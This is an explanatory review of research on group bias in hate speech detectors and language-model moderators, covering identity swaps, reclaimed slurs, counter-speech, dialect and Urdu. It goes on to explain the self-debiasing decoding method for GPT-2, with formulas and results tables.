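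Later tests found the same weakness in other trained detectors. One of Röttger and colleagues' fine-tuned models correctly classed only 21% of neutral statements, such as "I live with two Muslims", as not hateful, and the other 59%. Perspective API's score for identity attacks was right for 84% of neutral statements but only 54% of positive ones such as "I love immigrants". *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) found that merely mentioning certain groups raised the hate scores of both commercial and academic detectors. The detectors also confused hate with negative emotion in general, so they could flag people who were angry about hate. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and concluded that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

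Current language models seem to have much less of this problem on simple sentences. In Wang and Song's results, GLM flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's non-hateful statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group, but eight of the 13 statements about Black people that it wrongly flagged used reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the templates shared by all seven groups, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the other apparent gaps in false positives also shrank towards zero, but the gaps in missed hate remained.

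This part of the test is less sensitive, however. It has only 96 shared non-hateful templates, so one more false positive raises a group's error rate by about one percentage point. The templates are also clearly harmless, whereas a real comment may mention a group in the middle of a complaint about something else.

Evidence from real comments is less reassuring. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer ten questions about each of 5,990 comments from *Measuring Hate Speech*. They used human ratings to estimate how hateful each comment was, then checked whether each model rated comments about a particular group more or less harshly than that estimate and the model's general strictness would predict. The difference was statistically significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models rated comments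 about Muslims as more hateful than expected, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than expected.

The method adjusts for how hateful a comment is but not for its wording, and it uses human ratings as the standard, so some of the differences may reflect the raters' biases. With thousands of comments, even small differences can be statistically significant. Still, when Sachdeva and Boudol read the comments on which models and people disagreed most, they found that models tended to call a comment hate speech when negative language appeared near a group's name. They suspect safety training causes this. HateCheck's neutral and positive sentences would not reveal this tendency, because they contain no negative language.

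### How much the choice of model matters

Models also disagree about the same sentence, and more so for some groups than for others. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) put each of 125 groups into the same 7,668 hostile sentences, making 958,500 in total. The sentences used stock phrases such as "are a plague on society", and some added a call for violence. Fasching and Lelkes scored them with seven systems: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, Perspective API, and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. The table shows average hate scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

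| Group named | Mistral's moderation service | OpenAI's moderation service | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| "Woke people" | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The systems agreed most on a few severe slurs. Scores varied more for groups defined by education, class or a shared interest than for those defined by race, gender or sexual orientation.

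Much of the disagreement between systems probably reflects different definitions of hate speech rather than errors. The prompt asked the language models to rate a text "for hate speech" without saying who could be a target, and the 125 groups included Republicans, anti-vaxxers and members of the Ku Klux Klan. Two systems can reasonably differ on whether contempt for the Klan is hate speech. The disagreement about Christians is harder to defend, because nearly every list of protected characteristics includes religion.

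The wording of the prompt mattered less than the choice of model. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each model's verdicts agreed closely across prompts (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9). The models were from 2024, and the sentences were mostly blunt, which makes agreement easier.

The language models gave both a score and a yes-or-no flag, and the score at which they began to flag text depended on the group. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and over 0.6 for slurs against Black people. A platform that applied a single threshold to the scores would therefore treat some groups differently from a platform that used the flags, even with the same model and prompt.

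The researchers also tested 318,750 positive sentences, such as "All Muslims are great people". When the group's name was not a slur, five of the seven systems gave average hate scores below 0.02, while Perspective API and Mistral's moderation service averaged around 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise of white nationalists above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it 0.02. Neither result is plainly wrong, because such praise does not attack white nationalists but may well be hostile to others.

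### Running the test on one's own prompt

A moderator can begin with HateCheck's shared templates, but sentences from the platform are a better guide to the model's errors there. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) swapped group terms in real comments and used equal numbers of examples for each group. A language model can write the swapped versions. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), one of the prompts told the model to keep the toxicity level unchanged and make sure the new sentence made sense. A person should then read every version and discard all versions of a sentence if the correct answer differs between groups.

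The moderator should run all the versions with the prompt, model and threshold that the platform uses, and calculate excess error separately for hateful and harmless sentences. The moderator needs a few hundred hateful templates to detect gaps like those in Wang and Song's study. With 325 templates, DeepSeek's excess error of 4.4 points had a margin of error of about two points. With 100, the margin would be about four points, and the gap would be hard to distinguish from chance.

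A useful control is to replace a group's name with another neutral name for the same group, such as "Muslims" with "Muslim people". If that changes as many verdicts as switching to a different group, the detector is sensitive to wording in general, and the result is not evidence of bias. If switching groups changes clearly more verdicts, the moderator can read the model's reasons on the templates with split verdicts, revise the prompt or try another model, and repeat the test on new sentences. Sending low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers is unlikely to close the gap. In Wang and Song's test, the models' average confidence in their wrong verdicts did not differ systematically between groups, so the missed statements about women did not stand out as doubtful.

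## Reclaimed slurs, quoted hate, dialect and script

Whether a sentence containing a slur is harmful often depends on who wrote it, but an identity-swap test assumes that the correct label doesn't. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 tweets in which non-binary users had used a slur without apparent malice, and made versions of each with eight LGBTQ slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the versions harmful if the writer belonged to the group that the slur names, and 82.4% harmful if the writer did not. A detector that receives only the text gives the same label whoever the writer is, so for about two thirds of these texts its label must be wrong for one of the two groups of writers.

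A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it targets use it to express pride or belonging. A bare prompt such as "Is the following text hateful?" doesn't specify whether the writer is a member of that group.

### An audit of reclaimed slurs

In November 2026, Chance and Chang published an audit of how well eight systems recognize reclaimed slurs. They used 300 texts, 100 each for the n-word (used against Black people), the f-word (against gay people) and the b-word (against women). At least five members of the relevant community labelled each text. They had to assume that the writer was also a member, and say whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Chance and Chang counted pride and camaraderie as "reclaimed" and "neither" as "derogatory", then took the majority label, which was "reclaimed" for about 59% of the texts. *Learning from the Worst* supplied 141 of the texts,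 which its annotators had written to fool a classifier rather than as ordinary posts.

Four of the systems were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama), and four were built for moderation (Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). The researchers asked the general-purpose models whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard can't answer that question, so a flag from them counted as "derogatory". The general-purpose models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the audit is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

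Chance and Chang measured agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model marks 40% of the texts as reclaimed, while the labels mark 59%. If the model picked its 40% at random, it would match the labels on 0.59 × 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.60, or 48% of the texts. If it matches them on 60%, kappa is (0.60 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 0.23. A negative kappa means the model matches the labels less often than random picks would.

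Over all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. For the n-word, nearly every system had a negative value, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and most of the derogatory ones, for an accuracy of 37%. It let through only about a dozen texts, all of them derogatory. WildGuard was designed to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts, but a platform that replaced Perspective API with it would silence everyone who used these words as the annotators' communities do. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, although its written policy only prohibits content that demeans or dehumanizes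 people.

Some of the low agreement comes from the labels. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected labels from six to nine people per slur. The annotators' agreement on whether a use was reclaimed (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.211 for the b-word, 0.096 for the f-word and −0.025 for the n-word. One annotator read a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. When annotators agree no more than they would by chance, their majority vote is close to arbitrary, and no detector could match it reliably. The systems' kappa was also highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, so their poor result on the n-word doesn't by itself show that they understand Black users' language worst.

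The evidence of unequal treatment is better for Perspective API. Chance and colleagues also asked the annotators whether they would want a moderation model to report each text as hate speech, first if the writer belonged to the group and then if the writer was an outsider. They compared Perspective API's score for identity attacks with the share of annotators who said yes.

| Average gap between Perspective API's score and the share of annotators who would report the text | Writer is a member | Writer is an outsider |
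|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective API's scores for texts containing the n-word were much closer to the scores annotators wanted when outsiders used it. Every such text scored at least 0.40, including one that paraphrased lyrics by the rapper Noname. The high score for "Smoking 20 f\*gs at once is insanity" was a simpler mistake, because "f\*gs" here is British slang for cigarettes.

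### What definitions changed

Chance and Chang also tried a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". F1 for reclaimed uses rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. The longer prompt also told every model except ShieldGemma, which got a different addition, to assume that the writer was a member of the community, so the definitions may not explain all of the other three models' gains. The annotators had made the same assumption, but the shorter prompt did not mention it, so the models had been given a different question from the annotators.

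The researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, and its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 rose because violation scores fell for both reclaimed and derogatory uses, which moved more texts below the threshold of 0.5, and most of the texts were reclaimed. The model had not become better at telling the two uses apart. Scores fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, but for the n-word the drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word the scores of derogatory uses fell more. A program that always answers "reclaimed" would have an F1 of 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's 0.64. A moderator could get a similar gain by raising the threshold, but would also miss more real abuse.

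The definitions changed the models' explanations more clearly than their judgement. Without definitions, the explanations mentioned things such as emojis, hashtags and power dynamics. When the prompt included definitions, the models repeated its vocabulary whichever label they chose. For example, "reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

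### Quoting hate to condemn it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Counter-speech, which challenges hateful posts, often has to mention hateful language, as in "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". A detector that relies only on the words will flag counter-speech along with the hateful posts it challenges.

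Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested GPT-4 on hateful statements and replies that experts had written to them. It flagged 8.9% of the replies and caught 80.0% of the hateful statements. The researchers then explained the difference between using and mentioning hateful language in the prompt, added examples, and told the model to work out which the text did before giving a verdict. With these changes, GPT-4 flagged 1.6% of the replies and caught 77.6% of the hateful statements. The explanation alone reduced the share of flagged replies to 5.4%, and the examples alone reduced it to 5.0%.

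This worked better than the addition to ShieldGemma's policy, probably because the text usually shows whether a writer rejects the quoted words but may not show who the writer is. The test was small, though, so the 8.9% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Quotation marks didn't seem to help GPT-4, which flagged two of the seven replies that contained them and six of the 83 that did not, but seven replies are too few to be sure. Gligorić and colleagues warn that exempting counter-speech could protect hateful posts written to look like it.

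Some newer models still make this mistake. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of 173 HateCheck cases that quote hate to challenge it. Its explanations acknowledged the quotation but objected to the quoted words anyway. (Llama-3 had done far worse in Melis and colleagues' tests, with an error rate of 93.75% on counter-speech.)

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, September 2026) presents a stricter test in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. It has 416 sentences, 326 of them in 163 pairs. The two sentences in a pair are nearly the same but have opposite labels. In 72 pairs, both sentences contain the same slur. For example, the test labels "She was called [slur]" misogynistic and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" not misogynistic. A pair counts as correct only if the detector labels both sentences correctly.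 A filter that flags every slur would label half the sentences in these 72 pairs correctly but get no pair right. The best of five simple classifiers labeled 93% of the sentences with slurs correctly but got only 82% of the pairs right.

A large language model got every sentence in the test right, but this is only an upper bound on how well such models would do. The same model had written the test, and although it did not see the labels while answering, its exposure to the design gave it an advantage that no other model would have. The sentences are also short and follow templates, unlike real posts. Yadav and Bhardwaj provide a program for testing other models but had not run it. They treat the perfect score as independent confirmation of their labels, but a model is likely to agree with a test that it wrote.

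At least one label is debatable: "She was called [slur]" reports an insult, and the woman's friend could have written it to complain. In its own run, the model marked as borderline two sentence patterns that report a slur without condemning it. A detector that did not flag such a sentence would lose credit for the pair, although many readers would agree with its decision.

### African American English

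Dialect can also mislead a detector when a post contains no slur. According to Chance and Chang's review of earlier work, trained hate speech classifiers associate features of African American English with toxicity. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, measured this for toxic-bert, a widely used trained classifier. On average, it scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as text in Standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for identity hate. These ratios don't show how many posts a platform would wrongly remove. If the average identity hate scores were 0.044 and 0.005, for instance, the ratio would be 8.8, but few posts might reach a removal threshold of 0.5.

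A general-purpose model that answers a direct question has not gone through the same training on toxicity labels, so it may not share this bias. But it could acquire a similar one from reward models, which developers often use to score a chatbot's answers during training and steer it towards answers that people prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences with 4% lower accuracy on average when texts were in African American English, and often preferred the mainstream version of a text. A chatbot trained on such scores might learn to treat the dialect as worse writing. The experiment did not test whether it would also call the dialect hateful.

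Moderators could check their own detector by having speakers of both dialects rewrite the same posts, some harmless and some hateful, and asking the model the same question about each version. Comparing posts by different people would mix the effect of dialect with the effect of topic. Identity swaps avoid the same problem when testing group names.

### Hate missed in Urdu

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, August 2026) examined Urdu, which has 246 million speakers and which Perspective API does not support. Urdu is usually written in Nastaliq, a style of the Perso-Arabic script, but many people type it in Latin letters online. The researchers took about 4,400 texts from five datasets, three in Nastaliq and two in Latin letters, and had five models label each text as hate, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the texts into English and labelled its own translations.

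| Model | Label changed | Flagged in English but not in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the last column the "missed-in-Urdu" rate. It is a percentage of all texts, including harmless ones, so the rate among harmful texts alone would be higher. But some of the texts counted as missed may not be harmful, because the measure doesn't use human labels and a translation can be harsher than the original.

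The researchers attribute the changes to the script, not to poor comprehension, but their own check does not settle this. They translated 125 of the texts into English with two other systems, Google Translate and NLLB-200, and had three of the models label both versions. Depending on the model, the two versions received different labels in 14% to 23% of cases. Changing the translator therefore changed about as many labels as changing the language. Much of the instability may come from ordinary sensitivity to wording or from translation errors.

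For every model, labels changed least often on the two datasets in Latin script. The models may handle Urdu better in Latin script, but the datasets also differ in their posts and kinds of labels. A fair comparison would use the same posts in both scripts.

The missed-in-Urdu rate also leaves out hate that a model misses in both languages, and there may be a lot of it. Annotators had labelled as hate 1,216 texts that all five models called normal in the original. Some of those labels are probably wrong (the researchers mention one on a post defending a religious minority), but nobody has reviewed the rest. A platform could run its detector on both the original and a translation and have an Urdu speaker read the posts where the two results differ. With these models, the Urdu speaker would have to read between a sixth and a third of all posts.

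### Telling the model who is speaking

One possible remedy for reclaimed slurs is to tell the model who wrote the post. Dorn and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt, such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." On posts by ingroup members, GPT-3.5's F1 for harmful posts rose from 0.31 to 0.39, but Llama 2 and Mistral hardly improved. Flagging every post would have given about 0.27. When the prompt also included four worked examples, GPT-3.5 reached 0.47 and Llama 2 reached 0.53, while Mistral fell to 0.30. Even Llama 2 was wrong about 60% of the ingroup posts it flagged.

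The sentence helped more with posts by outsiders. When the prompt included the information that the writer was not a member, GPT-3.5 caught 80% of the harmful posts, up from 64%. These models are from 2023, and newer ones may use such information better.

Some posts clearly show that the writer belongs to the group, for example by saying "some of us." Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on these posts, with an F1 of at most 0.24. But F1 is misleading here, because apparently only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, and precision tends to be low when harm is so rare. By a rough calculation from the published figures, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless posts in this set, compared with about 80% of all harmless posts by group members. It seems to have made some use of the signs of membership, but far too little.

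Those experiments supplied the writer's group membership as a fact, but a platform often has only a profile. In a competition on recognizing reclaimed LGBTQ slurs, teams could add the writer's profile text to Italian and Spanish posts. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding profiles lowered macro-F1 for more than half of the systems entered both with and without them. The largest gain was about 0.03. Most entries were fine-tuned classifiers, but one system that used Claude 4.5 Haiku gained 0.01 in Italian and lost 0.01 in Spanish. Many profiles contained only generic text such as "Music lover" or "Madrid".

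Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict from people's posts and profiles whether they belonged to the LGBTQ community. Their full system did no better than an ordinary BERT classifier. In an ethics note, they say they do not endorse using the model to identify or infer anyone's LGBTQ identity. Platforms have good reason to avoid such guesses, because a wrong one could excuse abuse or silence a member of the group, and a correct one could expose someone who has not come out. Relying on what users say about themselves is less intrusive, but a hostile user can lie in a profile.

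Showing the model the thread raises fewer privacy concerns than guessing things about the writer, because the platform already has the thread. It can also resolve ambiguity. One of Gligorić and colleagues' examples of counter-speech is the question "What do you mean by being forced fed?", which makes sense only as a reply to a post claiming that schools force Islam on children. Including the earlier post would explain the question, but it would also add hateful text to the prompt, and the model may not separate quoted words from the writer's own. The prompt should therefore clearly mark which post to judge, and moderators should check that harmless replies to hateful posts still pass.

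Community norms can go in the prompt as a rule for the whole forum, which avoids classifying individual users. A blanket statement that reclaimed slurs are allowed is risky, as ShieldGemma's scores show. A rule about how the writer uses the word may work better. Dorn and colleagues' annotators mostly objected to slurs from members when the writer aimed them at someone else, and were more tolerant of outsiders who quoted or discussed a slur. Moderators could try adding:

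> Do not count a slur that the writer applies to themselves, or one that the writer quotes to report, discuss or condemn it. Count a slur that the writer uses to insult someone, even if the writer may belong to the same group.

This rule still doesn't cover friends who affectionately use words that could be an insult from a stranger. Chance and Chang recommend sending cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers. Because members of the same community often disagreed about these posts, the forum would also have to decide in advance what to do when its reviewers disagree.

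## Using the model's own recognition of toxicity to change what it writes

Language models both judge and write hateful text, so a chatbot developer may want to use the model's knowledge of toxicity to improve its output. Schick and colleagues proposed a way to do this in the paper that introduced self-diagnosis. The yes-or-no question used in self-diagnosis judges a finished text without changing it, so on its own it could only help someone generate many texts and discard the toxic ones. Schick and colleagues considered this too inefficient, and useless when a model produces toxic text every time. People often mistakenly describe their method as having the model check whether its text is toxic and write something else if the answer is "Yes".

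The paper's method, self-debiasing, puts a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:" in front of the user's text instead of asking a question. The added sentence encourages the model to write what the developer wants to avoid. Nobody sees this output; the software only checks which words the added sentence makes more likely and lowers their probability in the normal output.

### The algorithm step by step

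Suppose GPT-2 has to continue "The driver got out and called me an". The software runs the model on this text to get the probabilities of the next word (strictly, the next token). It then runs the model again on a second prompt, which consists of "The following text contains rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language:" and the same text. For each word w, it takes the difference:

difference(w) = p(w | text) − p(w | second prompt)

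If the difference is zero or positive, the second prompt has not made the word more likely, and the software leaves it alone. If the difference is negative, the word gets a penalty:

factor(w) = 1 if difference(w) ≥ 0, otherwise e^(λ × difference(w))

The decay constant λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. After multiplication by these factors, the probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software divides each by their total:

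new p(w) = factor(w) × p(w | text) / Σ factor(v) × p(v | text)

The sum runs over all words v. The software picks a word from the new distribution, adds it to both prompts and starts again.

Say "idiot" has a probability of 0.10 normally and 0.16 after the second prompt, a difference of −0.06. The last column assumes that no other word gets a penalty.

| λ | Factor | New probability of "idiot" |
|---|---|---|
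| 10 | e^(−0.6) = 0.55 | 5.7% |
| 50 | e^(−3) = 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

The formula gives 0.002 at λ = 100, but Schick and colleagues kept the factor at 0.01 or above in their experiments, for a reason explained below.

To avoid several attributes at once, the software runs a second prompt for each attribute and uses the lowest of the differences. If "idiot" rises to 0.16 after the prompt about rudeness but falls to 0.08 after the one about sexually explicit language, the lowest difference is still −0.06. With six attributes, the model must run seven times for every word instead of once.

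The penalty depends on the absolute change in probability, so a slur that rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.010, gets a factor of 0.91 at λ = 10 and hardly becomes less likely. A harmless common word that rises from 0.30 to 0.36 gets the same factor as "idiot". Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so unless they are identical, the second prompt must make at least one word more likely. Some harmless words will therefore almost always get a penalty, even where no offensive word would fit.

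### Why not ask for harmless text

A simpler method would be to put "The following text does not contain a threat:" in front of the user's text. Schick and colleagues chose the indirect method partly because language models of the time often ignored negation, so the word "not" might have had little effect. Another reason was that the indirect method easily handles several attributes.

The main reason given for using self-debiasing instead of requesting harmless text is that such a request changes too much. A person who reads "The following text is not racist:" expects a text that somebody could mistake for racist, or at least one about race. "The sun is shining" would be a strange continuation. A model trained on human writing is likely to reproduce this expectation and drift towards the topic it should avoid. Self-debiasing keeps the relative probabilities of any two unpenalized words the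 same, so if "taxi" was twice as likely as "ambulance" before, it remains twice as likely.

### Results on difficult prompts

The main test used 1,225 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that lead many language models to write highly toxic text. GPT2-XL continued each by 20 tokens, with second prompts for all six Perspective API attributes. Perspective API labeled each text for these attributes, as in the self-diagnosis test. The average rate in the table is the mean over the six attributes.

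| GPT2-XL | Average rate | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.4% | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| Word filter | 27.2% | 44.5% | not measured |
| Word filter and λ = 10 | 22.2% | 36.5% | not measured |
| Retrained on harmless text | 32.8% | 51.5% | 18.8 |
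| Retrained and λ = 10 | 25.0% | 40.8% | 18.9 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, in this case Wikipedia articles:

perplexity = e^(−average of log p(correct next token))

A perplexity of 17.5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 17.5 equally likely tokens. A single correct token with a probability of zero would make the perplexity infinite, so the penalty never removes a word completely. At the strongest setting, perplexity rises to 21.4, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability of the correct token from 5.7% to 4.7%.

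The word filter blocked 403 terms and worked about as well as self-debiasing at λ = 10. It takes less compute, but somebody has to write the list, and this one included "tied up" and "make me some", which are harmless in most contexts. For the retrained version, the researchers trained GPT2-XL further on 10,000 web documents that Perspective API had scored as harmless. This version worked worst, even though Perspective API was used both to choose its training documents and to score its output. Adding self-debiasing improved both the word filter and the retrained model.

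The wording of the second prompt affected the results. Single keywords such as "rude" and "racist" at λ = 100 gave an average rate of 22.3% and a perplexity of 19.5. Full descriptions at λ = 50 lowered both, so GPT2-XL used information in the descriptions that the keywords lacked.

Perspective API is a doubtful measure of self-debiasing, because its scores depend heavily on individual words and self-debiasing works on individual words. It gave one harmless continuation, about a man who is "a big shot", a 76% probability of being a threat. The human evaluation is therefore an important check. Crowd workers called far fewer of GPT2-XL's texts toxic than Perspective API did, but their average rate on 100 of the prompts also fell, from 25.2% to 12.7% at λ = 100. This 50% reduction is close to the 55% that Perspective API reported for the same prompts. The workers also rated the self-debiased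 texts slightly more fluent and coherent, so the higher perplexity did not noticeably harm the writing, at least in texts this short.

At the strongest setting, almost three in ten continuations still counted as toxic. In one example, the opening quoted a man in the middle of a threat, and GPT2-XL wrote "I'm going to kill you" three times, both without self-debiasing and with it at λ = 10. The formula helps explain such failures, because the method is weakest when the model is already almost certain to write something toxic. If a word already has a probability of 0.95, the second prompt can raise it by at most 0.05, so at λ = 10 its new probability is still at least 0.92.

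The method also evaluates each word using only the text before it. A word that looks bad halfway through a sentence may be fine once the sentence is complete, as when a writer quotes an insult to reject it.

### Mixed results on stereotypes

Perspective API has no separate score for sexism or racism, so Schick and colleagues also used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyping than the other. For example, one pair contains the claim that fat people "can never really be attractive" and the same claim about thin people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyping sentence, and 50% would mean no preference. For this test, the second prompt began "The following text discriminates against people because of their", followed by a characteristic such as religion.

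| Score on CrowS-Pairs | Unchanged | Self-debiasing, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, all pairs | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| BERT-large, all pairs | 59.7% | 56.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, all pairs | 65.5% | 58.8% |
| BERT-base, sexual orientation | 67.9% | 77.4% |
| BERT-large, sexual orientation | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, sexual orientation | 64.3% | 67.9% |

The overall scores improved, but those for sexual orientation got worse for every model. One pair in that category is "You can't trust gay guys at all" and the same sentence about straight guys. Both discriminate against people for their sexual orientation, so a prompt that encourages discrimination can make both more likely, and the penalty doesn't favour the less stereotyping sentence. Some categories contain only a few dozen pairs, though, so part of the change may be due to chance.

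*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) found that self-debiasing consistently lowered the stereotype scores of BERT and GPT-2 on CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, StereoSet. It also warned against relying on these tests alone, because repeating a model's training can change its score considerably.

### Whether the description does the work

The effect of self-debiasing should depend on the description in the second prompt. If that prompt encourages polite text, the algorithm penalizes polite words and the output should become ruder. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) tested this in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, using GPT-2 Large on about 1,200 difficult prompts at λ = 100.

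| Second prompt announces | Average attribute rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (no self-debiasing) | 22.2% | |
| Rude or otherwise undesired language | 9.7% | −56% |
| Polite or otherwise desirable language | 13.0% | −42% |
| Random letters | 15.8% | −29% |
| Nothing (a blank space) | 19.0% | −15% |

The correct description worked best, so its content does contribute. But a description announcing polite language also reduced toxicity, when the algorithm should have had the opposite effect, and random letters achieved about half of the full reduction. The choice of prompts is a likely reason. When the most probable continuations are toxic, almost any disturbance that makes some of them less probable will make the output milder. GPT-2 may also treat "polite" and "rude" much alike, since both words suggest that the text's tone is worth mentioning. The researchers repeated the test on ordinary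 prompts, but the rate without self-debiasing was only 0.25%, or about three texts in 1,200 for each attribute, which is too few to show much.

How well the method works also depends on the undesired attribute. Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023), in *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*, repeated the experiments with GPT2-XL and added two attributes. Average scores fell by about 50% for the original six, but by only 27% for insults and 21% for political bias. Yet the model's self-diagnosis accuracy was 72% for insults, the highest of the eight attributes, so judging a complete text and avoiding an attribute word by word are evidently different abilities.

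GPT2-XL originally continued a prompt about Donald Trump's friends and supporters with "Trump is not a man of his word", and the self-debiased version continued it with "the president has no idea what he's talking about". The new sentence omits the name, but the scoring service rated it as more politically biased. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the algorithm censors words instead of removing bias. This is a serious problem for reducing racism or sexism, because a remark about lowering standards to hire more women contains no word that a penalty could usefully target.

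Self-debiasing also did worse on a much larger model. In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) measured toxic text and disrespect towards groups on six sets of prompts. For GPT2-XL, self-debiasing reduced them by an average of 46%, the best result of three methods. For BlenderBot 3, Meta's 175-billion-parameter conversational model, it had little effect on average, and on RealToxicityPrompts the toxicity rate rose from 2.2% to 2.8%. Adding an instruction to the prompt cut the rates for BlenderBot 3 by 28% but did not reliably help GPT2-XL. Esiobu and colleagues suspect that large models respond better to instructions and are harder to manipulate by reweighting words. They compared only two models, which also differ in training data, so size may not be the whole explanation.

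### What detoxification does to text about minorities

Making a model less likely to write toxic words may also make it worse at predicting text that mentions minorities or is written in African American English. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four detoxification methods on a medium-sized GPT-2. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream white American English, but by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Without detoxification, the model's perplexity on tweets in African American English was about three times as high as on mainstream versions of the same tweets. With another method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

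Crowd workers also judged the detoxified models' continuations worse than ordinary GPT-2's when the opening was in African American English. The detoxified models tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods used, where too many comments that are in African American English or mention a minority are labelled toxic. Self-debiasing uses no labelled comments, so it avoids this cause, but it may still have the same effect. One of its second prompts introduces the text as containing "negative or hateful language targeting someone because of their identity". Such language has to name an identity, so the prompt probably makes words like "Muslim" more likely, and the algorithm would then penalize them in harmless sentences too. Xu and colleagues didn't test self-debiasing, but they expected methods based on prompts to show similar biases. Schick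 and colleagues measured perplexity only on Wikipedia articles, which would hardly reveal the problem.

Stranisci and colleagues documented a version of this problem in the word filter. Their audit of web sentences included the filter's list, which Google used to clean T5's training data. The list matched 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Both figures are inflated, like the others in the audit, and the group names may explain only part of the gap. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that current techniques can still suppress legitimate dialect, mixtures of languages and expressions of identity.

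### Telling the model what to avoid

The direct request that Schick and colleagues rejected became practical once developers trained models to follow instructions. Morabito and colleagues put "Be positive, polite, respectful" and a few similar words in front of difficult prompts. This lowered the average attribute rate of text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, from 11.9% to 7.2%. An instruction to be rude and hateful raised it to 32.6%, so the model was responding to the meaning of the words, but GPT-2 failed the same test.

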